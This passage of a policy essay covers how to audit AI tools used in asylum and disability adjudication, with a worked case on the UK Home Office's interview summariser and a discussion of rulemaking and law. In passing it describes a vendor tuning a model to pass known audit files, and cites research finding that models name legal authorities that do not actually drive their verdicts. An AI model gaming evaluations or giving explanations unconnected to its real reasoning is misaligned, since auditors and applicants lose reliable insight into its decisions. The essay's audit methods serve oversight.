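*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring an update by the share of test cases whose outcome changes. If a new version decides 20 of the 200 files differently, the figure is 10%. An auditor should also record the direction of each change, since ten changes each way would leave the grant rate unchanged, while twenty new denials would cut it by ten percentage points. As *RADE* acknowledges, the measure can't detect a change in content, such as a longer list of discrepancies, when the outcome stays the same.

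### Step 6: Look for what a summary leaves out

A summary makes no recommendation, so an auditor can't audit it by counting grants. Some of its policy choices lie in which facts it leaves out, and AI checkers are bad at finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such checkers on notes of medical consultations, after removing a fact from some notes and adding or altering one in others. Checkers that had read the consultation transcript scored the flawed note below the original 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, where guessing would give 50%.

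A checker asked only whether a note is missing anything has no text to examine. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of their two methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. People therefore have to do much of this checking, at least in a sample of files.

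The auditor should build the list of facts from the interview transcript or recording, because summaries written by people aren't reliable enough to check against. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The auditor also has to decide which facts are important. Two models rating the same medical details agreed barely more often than chance until the researchers gave them written criteria. In an asylum audit, such criteria would involve an open policy question, because the importance of a corrected date depends partly on how much doubt to tolerate.

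For each fact, the list should note whether it helps the applicant or counts against them. Suppose that 50 interviews contain 1,000 facts of each kind, and the summaries omit 300 of the helpful ones and 120 of the others. The summaries then omit helpful facts two and a half times as often, which the overall omission rate of 21% doesn't show. To find out whether this affects decisions, the auditor can restore the missing facts in half the summaries and see whether adjudicators grant more of those claims.

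### Step 7: Keep some cases unassisted

With practice, adjudicators may stop checking every recommendation, or they may learn to ignore a tool that raises too many alarms. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes.

Hiding the model's output on a random share of each adjudicator's cases seems the obvious solution, but it can underestimate the effect. Imagine these grant rates on close files:

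| Adjudicators | Grant rate on close files |
|---|---|
| Have never used the model | 50% |
| Using it for the first time | 44% |
| Using it after a year of practice | 32% |
| Have used it for a year, now deciding without it | 41% |

The model has lowered the grant rate by 18 percentage points, 6 immediately and another 12 as adjudicators used it. After a year, adjudicators' grant rate is 9 points lower than before even on files where they don't see the model's output. An agency that compared assisted and unassisted files from the same adjudicators would therefore find a gap of 9 points, half the real effect.

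Wang and Baiocchi recommend that some adjudicators never use the tool, some always use it, and others start and stop at different times. Their method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, so the agency should use a fixed version during the trial and test any update separately.

An experiment on word puzzles suggests why accuracy figures can miss this kind of drift. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether groups of words contained a given theme. People who saw AI recommendations didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy from those who didn't, but they required less evidence before saying yes. This threshold fell further during the experiment for those who saw recommendations alone or with explanations. People with more knowledge of the task were just as susceptible.

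Benk and Miller used two measures from signal detection theory that could also help an asylum auditor. Let *H* be the share of valid claims an adjudicator grants and *F* the share of invalid ones, and let *Z* convert each share into a position on a bell curve. Then:

ability to tell claims apart = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

strictness = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

If an adjudicator grants 70% of valid claims and 30% of invalid ones, their ability to tell claims apart is 1.05 and their strictness is zero. Suppose that after a year with the model they grant 58% and 20%. Their ability to tell claims apart is almost unchanged at 1.04, but their strictness has risen to 0.32. With equal numbers of valid and invalid claims, accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%, while twelve more of every hundred applicants with valid claims are refused. This calculation requires knowing the correct result, so it works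 only on files where a panel thinks the law requires one result. On close files, the auditor can compare grant rates.

Some cases should stay unassisted after the trial too. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) explain that a model updated using cases it has already influenced can give biased estimates, and they propose setting aside a group of people whose treatment doesn't depend on the model. If the tool is useful, that group loses its benefit, but under their method the total loss grows more slowly than the caseload. It grows in proportion to the number of cases raised to the power of two thirds, so eight times as many cases would mean about four times the loss. To measure drift as well, an agency would need to send the unassisted cases to adjudicators who don't use the tool.

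### Keeping the disagreement visible

An agency can also choose a design that hides less, such as a model that reports that about three in five adjudicators would grant a claim, instead of one that recommends denial. *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication* developed an early, related method that uses past decisions to estimate how often judges on a federal appeals court disagree. The agency can test its model's predictions on the five-reader files. If the model predicts 60% support on each of 100 files, about 300 of the 500 votes should be for a grant.

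A predicted split doesn't show who disagrees or why. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) addressed this in a system for identifying toxic online comments. Most such systems learn from the majority label for each training example, which overrides minority views without anyone having chosen to do so. Jury learning predicts how each labeller would judge a new comment. The operator specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system repeatedly draws matching labellers and combines their predicted votes. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the outcome.

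When Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, the moderators' choices changed 14% of the classifications, compared with the juries implied by the original data. An asylum agency could specify a jury of adjudicators with at least two years' experience, or one with equal numbers from each regional office, and see how many claims came out differently. Someone would still have to decide whose judgment counts, but that decision would be on record. Judges who fear dismissal might object to a system that predicts their individual votes.

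Later systems need less data from each person. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, describes methods that place labellers in a shared mathematical space, so that a model can learn about thousands of people who each labelled only a few items. One 2026 system, DEM-MoE, models how combinations of demographic characteristics affect judgments. Other methods directly predict the full distribution of opinions.

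Agencies often have only one decision per case, which makes all these methods hard to train. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) investigates whether language models can predict disagreement without multiple judgments per case, and cites earlier work in which they did so poorly. An agency shouldn't present a model's predicted disagreements to adjudicators as fact until it has compared them with how real readers disagree.

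### What an audit can't settle

A model's explanations can be misleading, though reading them would take less work than altering hundreds of files. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked seven open models to name the legal authority behind each verdict. The models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. But changing the authority changed the verdict only 30% to 76.7% of the time on European human rights and US Supreme Court cases, and at most 21.7% of the time on another set of American cases. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

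In a similar example from the Polish study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication in its definition of basic needs, but it didn't find a need for care more often as a result. An auditor can test whether the legal standard a model cites affects its decisions by replacing "well-founded fear" with the stricter "more likely than not" in the tool's instructions. A model that applies the standard should then deny more claims.

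People can also dispute the auditor's list of open questions. In the worked example, the model granted 11 fewer undocumented claims than the majority would have. Someone who thinks refugee law requires adjudicators to resolve doubt in the applicant's favour would call those denials errors, while a government lawyer might call them correct. Raman and colleagues go further and hold that no asylum decision is objectively correct. The auditor can't resolve this dispute but can make it less damaging by inviting both refugee lawyers and the agency to add questions, and by publishing the counts for each question so that people can agree on what the model did even if they disagree about whether it was right.

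If a vendor refuses to reveal its prompts, the auditor can still alter files and count decisions, because those tests need only the model's output. But without the prompts, the auditor will find it hard to tell whether strict decisions came from an instruction or from the model's defaults, and therefore what to change. A vendor that knows the test files could adjust its model to do well on them, so the auditor should keep some of them secret.

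### The access an auditor needs

Public records aren't enough for this work, because they leave out the merits of the claims. An auditor needs:

- complete case files, including interview recordings, under a duty of confidentiality
- enough adjudicator time for the blind readings (at two hours a file, five readings of 200 files take 2,000 hours, more than one person's working year)
- the full instructions, settings and decision thresholds, and the training target if the agency trained the model
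- permission to submit altered files repeatedly through the same system that adjudicators use
- the model's original outputs, before anyone edits them, with a record of what each adjudicator saw and then decided
- the exact model version behind every output
- notice before any change, and enough time with both versions to run them on the same files
- the right to publish the results.

The agency should put these terms in the contract before it buys the tool. The provider's disclosures may not be reliable enough on their own. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether outsiders can tell from public documentation when a deployed model has changed, and cites methods for detecting unannounced changes from a model's answers alone. An agency could use a simple version of these methods by submitting the same fifty files every week and investigating whenever the number of grants shifts by more than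 the model's usual variation.

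## A worked case: the British asylum summarisation tool

The Home Office gives its asylum caseworkers two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. Asylum Policy Search works like a chatbot, answering caseworkers' questions about conditions in the applicant's country by finding and summarising the relevant parts of the department's country reports. Neither tool recommends a decision, and the department requires caseworkers to read all the evidence and open the full country report.

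The Home Office has said publicly only that the summariser uses a large language model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The group spent six months obtaining documents and answers from the department, with help from two members of Parliament. Its earlier paper, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), had described the model as ChatGPT-4.

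The policy search tool reached every caseworker in July 2025, and the summariser followed from April 2026. On 28 April Alex Norris, then the asylum minister, told Parliament that the summariser was "not yet fully operational", so caseworkers probably made limited use of it that month.

### What the pilot could show

The Home Office tried the summariser in two asylum offices during two eight-week periods in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers 334 cases in which caseworkers had a summary and 95 in which they didn't. Caseworkers with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts, roughly 49 minutes instead of 72. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or left out information. Reviewers later scored a sample of decisions and approved a similar share from each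 group. The department concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions.

The time saving is believable, although caseworkers logged their own times. The evidence about decisions is much weaker. Caseworkers saw only summaries that a specialist had already approved, so the pilot tested the model together with a careful human check. The department then rolled out the model without that check. Nobody learned whether caseworkers notice the faults in a faulty summary, or what happens to the claim if they don't.

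The pilot was also too small to detect important changes in outcomes. If caseworkers normally grant about half of claims, a difference in grant rates of less than about 11 percentage points between groups of 334 and 95 cases would not have been statistically significant. If the tool had cut the grant rate from 50% to 40%, the effect could easily have gone undetected, yet it would mean 1,000 more refusals over 10,000 claims. The true threshold for significance was probably higher, because only 15 caseworkers at a time handled the comparison cases and their habits would have affected many of the results. The Home Office reported that outcomes didn't differ significantly for the most common nationality, but if that nationality made up a quarter of the cases, the difference would have had to reach about 23 points to be significant.

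Reviewers' scores can't fill this gap. The reviewers used Calibre, the Home Office's standard system for rating casework. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the department, gives reasons to be wary of it. In the year to March 2025, which includes the whole pilot, senior caseworkers checked the work of the specialists who score decisions and rated only 28% of it satisfactory. For a later period, inspectors calculated from the Calibre records that 54% of decisions met the quality standard, while the department calculated 62%, and they couldn't reconcile the two figures.

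The pilot had too few cases to detect a modest rise in wrong decisions, even with perfect scoring. Routine checks that year rated 7% of decisions as probably wrong. If reviewers had scored all 429 pilot cases, that share would have had to roughly double, to about 15%, for the difference to be statistically significant. They scored only a sample, so the rise would have had to be even larger. Reviewers could also approve opposite answers to an open policy question, as with the Social Security appeals office's "agree rate".

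The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers who had used summaries, and none thought a summary had influenced their decisions. But a caseworker cannot compare a decision with the one they would have made without the summary.

The pilot produced no evidence about consistency either, because only one caseworker decided each case. None of the department's six evaluation questions concerned disagreement between caseworkers. The department wanted the tool to save time, so this isn't really a failure by its own standards, but it means nobody can cite the pilot as evidence that summaries make asylum decisions more uniform.

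A gradual rollout could have answered some of these questions at little expense. If the department had chosen at random which offices got the summariser first, it could have compared thousands of decisions made with and without it. Detecting a five-percentage-point change in the grant rate would take about 1,600 cases in each group, or somewhat more to allow for differences between offices. Once every caseworker had the tool, that comparison was no longer possible.

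### What the live checks found

The best evidence on the summariser in ordinary use comes from the results of freedom-of-information requests, which Illingworth (2026) analyses in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Between April and July 2026, specialists checked 203 summaries, passing 139 and failing 45 (22%).

That leaves 19 summaries whose outcome is unclear. Specialists may have flagged them without failing them, since flagged summaries go to a second review along with the failures. The failure rate at the first check was between 22% and 32%, depending on how many of the 19 were unfit for use.

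The second review covered 56 summaries and failed 30. If all 45 of the original failures were among the 56, the second reviewers cleared at least 15 of them, which would mean the specialists disagreed fairly often about whether a summary was good enough. If the second review is treated as final, the failure rate is 30 out of 203, or 15%. Open Rights Group calls both figures significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

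The comparison suggests that the tool does worse in live use than the published figure implied, but the specialists applied different rules in the two settings. Missing information was a reason to remove a summary in the pilot, but it isn't enough by itself to fail one in the live checks, as described below. However, a summary can fail the live checks for being unhelpful, which the pilot's published criteria don't mention, and this could explain some of the increase.

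Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of summaries, assuming that the department handled about 70,000 cases in those four months, at 17,515 a month. The number of summaries was probably smaller, because the tool was not fully operational in April and handling a case doesn't always involve summarising an interview. Checking a small share can still give a reliable estimate of the failure rate. If specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the 22% figure is accurate to within about six percentage points, whether the total was 20,000 or 70,000.

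Even a small share of failures matters to applicants, because nobody checks the summaries outside the sample before caseworkers use them. The sample of 203 summaries is also too small to show whether failures are concentrated in one group. If it covered 20 nationalities equally, it would include only about ten summaries for each.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a special inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Suppose the tool produced only 10,000 summaries in that time and 15% were unfit for use. Caseworkers would then have reported fewer than one in 200 of the 1,500 bad summaries. Many people who notice a fault won't report it, as Illingworth points out, so the department can't treat so few reports as a sign that the summaries are good.

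The policy search tool has less quality control. Its pilot compared 270 assisted cases with 214 others and found that the tool saved 37 minutes per case, again with no apparent effect on decision quality. In April 2026 Alex Norris told Parliament that specialists were continuing to test it. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped. The tool has no published failure rate, although it has been available to every caseworker for more than a year. The department logs every question caseworkers ask the tool, which would make a later audit much easier.

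### Which facts a summary has to include

The specialists score each summary on five criteria. In September the Home Office explained that a summary fails if the specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it two or less for factual consistency. Another criterion is relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. Illingworth points out that a low relevance score can't make a summary fail.

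Suppose an Ethiopian applicant says that soldiers arrested her in 2014, and later in the interview says 2021. She explains that the first date came from the Ethiopian calendar, which runs seven to eight years behind the British one. A summary that gives both dates but omits her explanation contains nothing false, and it tells the caseworker what the claim is about. It could therefore pass even if the specialist gave it the lowest score for relevance. The specialist could still decide that the omission made the summary useless for orienting the caseworker, but the published rule doesn't require this.

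Most people would agree that the calendar belongs in the summary, but other facts are harder to judge. An applicant might spend most of the interview describing how police beat him after a protest, and mention once that his brother still lives safely in the same town. One caseworker might think the brother's safety is among the most important facts, because it suggests that the police don't pursue the family. Another might think it hardly matters, because the brother never protested. Whether a short summary includes the brother or leaves him out, it favours one caseworker's view of what makes a fear well-founded.

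Failing summaries for low relevance scores would be easy and would probably catch some serious omissions, but it would also let specialists' views about importance shape the tool. If specialists failed every summary that left out a safe relative, engineers would adjust the prompt until summaries always mentioned one, and every caseworker would read about that relative before opening the transcript. Under the present rule, what a summary includes depends on whoever wrote the prompt and, where the prompt is vague, on the model's defaults.

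The Home Office won't publish the prompt. Illingworth wrote a substitute and ran it a hundred times, but only the real prompt can show which facts the tool is instructed to keep. Applicants would know better than anyone what a summary had omitted. They may correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't show them the summary or tell them that it used AI.

### The Home Office's defence

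The department's main answer is that caseworkers decide. Alex Norris told Parliament that they cannot use the summariser to decide a claim and have to read all the evidence first. If they do, they should find the calendar explanation in the transcript, and a bad summary would only waste some time.

Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved in the pilot were minutes of reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead. This is slightly overstated, because someone who knows the outline of an account can read the details faster, and a caseworker returning to an interview after several days may need only a reminder. Some caseworkers in the pilot said they used the summaries as a reminder. But the pilot didn't record which pages anyone read, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from faster reading and how much from skipping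 pages.

Caseworkers have reasons to skip checking the summaries against the transcript. In the Tuckett survey of summer 2025, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. The pilot's summaries were also slow to check because they had no references showing where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left these out to keep the pilot technically simple.

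The minister also pointed to routine quality checks on whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. According to Illingworth, those checks don't cover the summary. A reviewer could confirm that the transcript was in the file and that the decision letter referred to it, without learning that the caseworker had relied on the summary for the disputed passage.

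There are better arguments for the tool than the ones ministers have used. Decisions were often poor before the summariser was introduced. In the case files they examined, Tuckett's inspectors found that caseworkers had failed to explore important facts in interviews or to assess them properly afterwards. A tired caseworker's notes on a 50-page transcript will also leave things out, and nobody has measured whether they leave out more than GPT-4o's summaries do. Inspectors also found that staff had used general chatbots such as Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, though managers said they had dealt with these cases. An approved tool that keeps records is easier to supervise than chatbots that staff use without permission.

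Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. It also questions whether the tools have sped anything up, since average monthly decisions from April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The drop is weak evidence that the tools don't work, because the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June, so caseworkers may have had fewer claims to decide.

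The group's criticism about secrecy is better supported. The government keeps a public register of the algorithms that departments use, and neither tool is on it. The Home Office says it is completing the records retrospectively, because development began before registration became mandatory. It has released its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner ruled that the department could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilot testing. Lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group think parts of the department's approach are probably unlawful.

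The tools may face some outside scrutiny. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the borders inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for next year. As of late October, the inspectorate had not announced an inspection of the tools. In its last asylum inspection, for which it gathered evidence before the summariser's full rollout, it devoted one paragraph to AI and called the policy search tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". The Home Office says that it monitors both tools regularly and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

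### What a newer model would fix

Some of the summariser's faults probably arise because it uses GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The Home Office would still face most of the choices in the right-hand column if it switched to a newer one.

| Fault | Would a newer model help? | What the department would still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| False statements in the summary | Probably a lot | How many errors to accept before a person must check every summary |
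| No references to the transcript | Somewhat, but this is mainly a design change | Whether caseworkers must open the passages |
| Missing facts that everyone considers important | Probably | Whether such an omission fails the summary |
| Missing facts whose importance people dispute | No | Which of them to include |
| Inconsistencies reported without the applicant's explanation | Yes, if the prompt asks for both | How prominently to report inconsistencies, and in what words |

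A better model could make these choices matter more. If summaries were nearly always accurate, caseworkers would have less reason to read the transcript closely and would rely more on the details the prompt prioritised. Guo's peer-review study suggests that a newer model might also list more real inconsistencies. The failure rate could fall from 22% to 2% while caseworkers refused more applicants. The live checks would show only the lower failure rate, because specialists score the summaries and don't follow what happens to the claims.

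The department may have to change models soon. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January, Bot Mutiny reports. WIRED describes the tools as running on GPT-4, and if the retirement also covers GPT-4o, the pilot and the live checks will have tested a different summariser from the one caseworkers use next year. Before switching, the Home Office could test whether caseworkers decide the same few hundred claims differently with the new model's summaries than with the current model's.

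## Deciding who settles the open questions, and by what procedure

An audit can show that an agency's model counts late disclosure heavily against asylum applicants, but someone still has to decide whether it should. The U.S. Social Security Administration made this kind of decision in 1978, when it publicly settled an open policy question for all disability claimants at once.

The agency adopted the grid, the table used to decide many claims at the last of the five steps, to settle which claimants can move to other work. Before that, it relied on vocational experts, who testified at hearings about which jobs a claimant could do. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted critics' complaints that these experts treated similar claimants inconsistently.

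### One claimant and the grid

Calmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for disability benefits in 1979 because of a bad back and high blood pressure. The judge decided that she couldn't return to her old job but could do "light work", which means lifting up to 20 pounds at times and up to 10 pounds frequently. She was 52, had a limited education, could read English fairly well and had done only unskilled jobs. These findings made her "not disabled" under the grid. The current version of the Social Security Administration's *Medical-Vocational Guidelines* shows that one different finding would have changed the result.

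| Findings about the claimant | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Light work, age 52, limited education, unskilled | 202.10 | Not disabled |
| The same, but only sedentary work | 201.09 | Disabled |
| The same as the first row, but age 55 | 202.01 | Disabled |
| The same as the first row, but illiterate | 202.09 | Disabled |

The facts themselves were open to dispute. One doctor had written that Campbell could return to "light-duty work", and another that she could lift no more than 10 pounds. The judge rejected the second report. Campbell said several times that she couldn't lift things, but Justice Brennan noted that the judge never asked her about it. She had no lawyer, and according to Justice Marshall nobody told her that her case depended on whether she could do light work. The agency later found her disabled from January 1981, partly because of emotional problems that the first judge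 hadn't explored.

The grid removes only the disagreement that vocational experts would have added, and it took away claimants' chance to respond to specific jobs. A federal appeals court had wanted the agency to name such jobs at the hearing so that claimants could explain why they couldn't do them, but the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) that this wasn't necessary. The number of jobs in the economy is the same for every claimant, so the agency could settle that issue once, by regulation, and consider each claimant's abilities at the hearing. Claimants may still show that no row describes them. The grid covers only limits on physical strength, so it doesn't decide a claim based solely on mental illness. Judges also aren't supposed to apply the age limits mechanically in borderline cases.

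People could object to the grid before it took effect. The agency proposed it in March 1978, allowed 60 days for comments and then added 30 more, according to the Federal Register (1978). Until then, state examiners had used internal guides that weren't available in the same form at every level of the system. In *Kirk v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, a federal appeals court described the guides as irregularly applied. Publishing the grid also let courts review it, and one found its age categories arbitrary.

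This public procedure was part of the reason Campbell lost. The Supreme Court held that claimants didn't need a chance to dispute the job figures at each hearing, because the rulemaking had already tested their accuracy. An agency that settles a question in a model's prompt can't rely on that reasoning unless outsiders had a similar chance to test its answer. The reasoning also applies only to questions that have the same answer for everyone. An agency could make a general rule about how much doubt to tolerate, but not about whether a particular applicant is lying.

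### Six ways to settle a question

Agencies and governments can settle an open policy question in several ways, and most of them don't involve asking the public first.

| Route | Who decides | Who is told | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Elected legislators | Everyone, usually before the vote | Voters, and people with a constitutional objection |
| Public rulemaking | The head of the agency | Everyone, before the rule takes effect | Anyone can comment, and people it affects can sue |
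| Binding precedent | Appeal judges or, in American immigration cases, the Attorney General | The parties, then everyone who reads the decision | The losing side, if a further appeal exists |
| Internal guidance | Agency managers | Staff, and the public if the agency publishes it | Usually only claimants whose own cases it affected |
| Hiring and dismissal | Whoever appoints adjudicators | The public may learn who left, but not what answer their replacements will give | Dismissed adjudicators, but hardly ever claimants |
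| A model's settings | Engineers, managers or a vendor | Often nobody outside the agency | Only people who find out about them |

A government can change outcomes through hiring and dismissal without announcing a new answer to any legal question. The American immigration bench has changed greatly since 2025, but applicants have no published statement of how much doubt its new judges will tolerate. Internal guidance can be much more open. The Social Security Administration publishes its staff manual, in which *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024), the page on the grid, gives greater consistency as the grid's purpose.

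Public rules also help with a problem that Taylor describes. Agencies need some control over their adjudicators to keep policy consistent, but this control threatens the adjudicators' independence. A published rule that a corrected date is not evidence of lying, for example, binds every judge without pressuring any of them to grant or deny a particular claim. By contrast, a supervisor who counts how often a judge is flagged as an outlier pressures that judge without having to identify a mistake.

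Deciding in the open lets people fight a harsh rule, though a government can still adopt one. In 2025 the Social Security Administration was preparing to change how age and education count in disability claims. Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute estimated that 500,000 people could lose access to disability insurance over ten years if the change cut eligibility by 10%, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). Mark Warshawsky, a former official at the agency, argued that the existing rules are wrongly based on the idea that middle-aged workers can't adapt to new kinds of jobs. More than 160 House Democrats opposed the plan, and in November 2025 the agency reportedly dropped it. The agency had never published the details, and the proposal isn't on its July 2026 agenda, according to the Empire Justice Center's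 *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda*.

An AI tool could have much the same effect without anyone proposing a rule. Suppose the agency adopted a model that summarised medical evidence, and its summaries led judges to find that more claimants in their early fifties could do light work. Many people like Campbell would move from a row of the grid that gives them benefits to one that doesn't. The grid itself would not change, so members of Congress would have no proposal to oppose.

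### Can advice be a rule?

The legal scholar Danielle Citron warned about hidden rules of this kind in her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*. Programmers can change policy when they turn it into code. Citron's main example was a Colorado benefits system into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. These led the state, for example, to refuse Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that weren't in the law. Officials would normally have to announce such a change and hear objections, but when the change is made in software, Citron wrote, "Citizens cannot see or debate these new rules" (quoted in Laqueur and Copus).

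The usual reply is that an advisory tool makes no rule, because a human can disregard it. American law gives this some support. Agencies don't have to invite public comment on general statements of policy that leave officials free to decide otherwise, although courts sometimes disregard the label when officials treat a statement as binding. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2016, after Eric Loomis objected that a judge had used a secret formula's risk score in sentencing him. The court acknowledged that the score described groups rather than Loomis himself, but thought this mattered less because judges could depart from it.

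An agency can measure whether adjudicators really depart from a tool's advice. Suppose a tool recommends denying 100 close claims. Adjudicators who haven't seen the recommendations grant 50 of them, and adjudicators who have seen them grant 20. A binding rule against these claims would have prevented all 50 grants. The recommendations prevented 30, so they had 60% of the effect of a binding rule. If the adjudicators who saw the recommendations had granted 48, the figure would be 4%, and the agency could fairly describe the tool as advice.

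By this measure, some real tools are mostly advisory. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the recommendation had about 19% of the effect of a binding rule. But the effect can be larger than average in close cases, as Albright's bail study showed, and most open policy questions arise in those cases.

The reply works less well for summaries. A judge can reject a recommendation they disagree with, but a caseworker can't correct a summary that omits something, such as the explanation for a wrong date, unless they know it's missing.

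Training courses and respected colleagues also influence adjudicators, so influence alone doesn't make something a rule. But a colleague's advice reaches only a few people, who can ask for reasons and get a different opinion from someone else. A model chosen by the agency gives every office the same advice. When a tool answers an open policy question and has a large measured effect on close cases, Citron's argument seems right, and the agency should settle the question in public first. For a tool with little effect, it would be enough to publish the instructions and keep measuring its effect.

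### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU, the United States and Britain regulate these tools differently, but in all three places the legal duties depend partly on how much officials rely on the output.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to help examine asylum applications, including to assess the reliability of evidence, or to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits. Agencies that use a high-risk system must have people oversee it and must tell people when it helps decide their cases. People also have a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

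In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended *Article 113* of the Act, so the main duties for the listed uses don't apply until 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the delay as a general pause in AI regulation.

Under the Act as adopted, a system on the list isn't high-risk if it doesn't materially influence the outcome, for example because it only does a preparatory task or detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions. A vendor might therefore argue that a summariser is only preparatory, or that an outlier flag only detects departures. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A trial that measured how much the tool changed decisions would be good evidence for or against the vendor's argument.

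European data protection law already restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An asylum authority whose staff nearly always followed a score would have trouble arguing that the score was only advice. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people subject to an automated credit assessment are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data, and that giving them a complicated formula isn't enough.

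In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to meet minimum standards, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency could argue that the rules don't cover a search tool or a summary because neither is a principal basis for a decision. Its own officials can also waive the standards in some circumstances, and the White House can change the memorandum without asking for public comment.

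Britain has no general AI statute, so the Home Office's asylum tools fall under older laws. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a joint legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March, examines how those laws apply. Its firmest conclusion is that fairness requires the department to tell applicants that it is using AI, explain how, and give them the output, and that the failure to do so is likely to be unlawful. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes one of the opinion's reasons, which is that the interview summary covers sensitive information that the applicant supplied and is well placed to correct.

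The other conclusions depend more on facts that the department hasn't released. Public bodies have to make reasonable inquiries before they act, and according to the opinion, there is a significant risk of a breach if the department doesn't properly assess the tools' accuracy, bias and effect on decisions. A refusal could be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary that left out relevant evidence or got an important fact wrong. Inaccurate summaries of personal data would also breach data protection law. Without a published equality assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the department has met its duty to consider how the tools affect different groups.

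This is legal advice for a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling. It found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original evidence, but that point looks weaker now because the asylum minister told Parliament in April that they must. The minister's statement doesn't answer the point about notice, because applicants still can't correct a summary they have never seen.

The government's own AI Playbook of February 2025 also tells departments to be open and to keep meaningful human control. Open Rights Group's June briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reports that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles and cited the pilots in its explanation. The pilots came before the Playbook, but both full rollouts came after it.

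### Choosing an answer and publishing it

An agency doesn't have to settle every question on the auditor's list. *Uniformity and Integrity in Immigration Law* argues that courts can hold officials to consistent legal standards, and require them to give reasons, while accepting that outcomes will differ. For each question, then, the agency can either settle it through a public process or leave it to adjudicators and make sure the tool doesn't settle it for them.

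To show that it has left a question open, the agency should check whether the tool changes either the grant rate or how often adjudicators disagree. Suppose that, without the tool, adjudicators grant half of the close claims that involve late disclosure, and any two of them disagree on 50% of these claims. With the tool, they still grant half but disagree on only 20%. The grant rate is the same, but the tool now determines the outcome of many claims that adjudicators used to decide differently from one another.

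When an agency settles a question, it should put the answer in the rule, but not the prompt. The grid took almost a year to go from proposal to effect, and some vendors replace their models more often than that. Keeping the prompt out of the rule would let engineers change the prompt or the model without a new round of public comment, as long as tests show the tool still follows the published answer. The agency should also publish the prompt so that people can see how it tried to carry out the rule.

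For an asylum tool that recommends decisions, the published record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Suggests a decision to the caseworker, who must read the whole file |
| Instructions | The full prompt, with the date of every change |
| Answers to open questions | "A corrected date is not evidence of lying", with the name of the official who adopted the rule and the authority for it |
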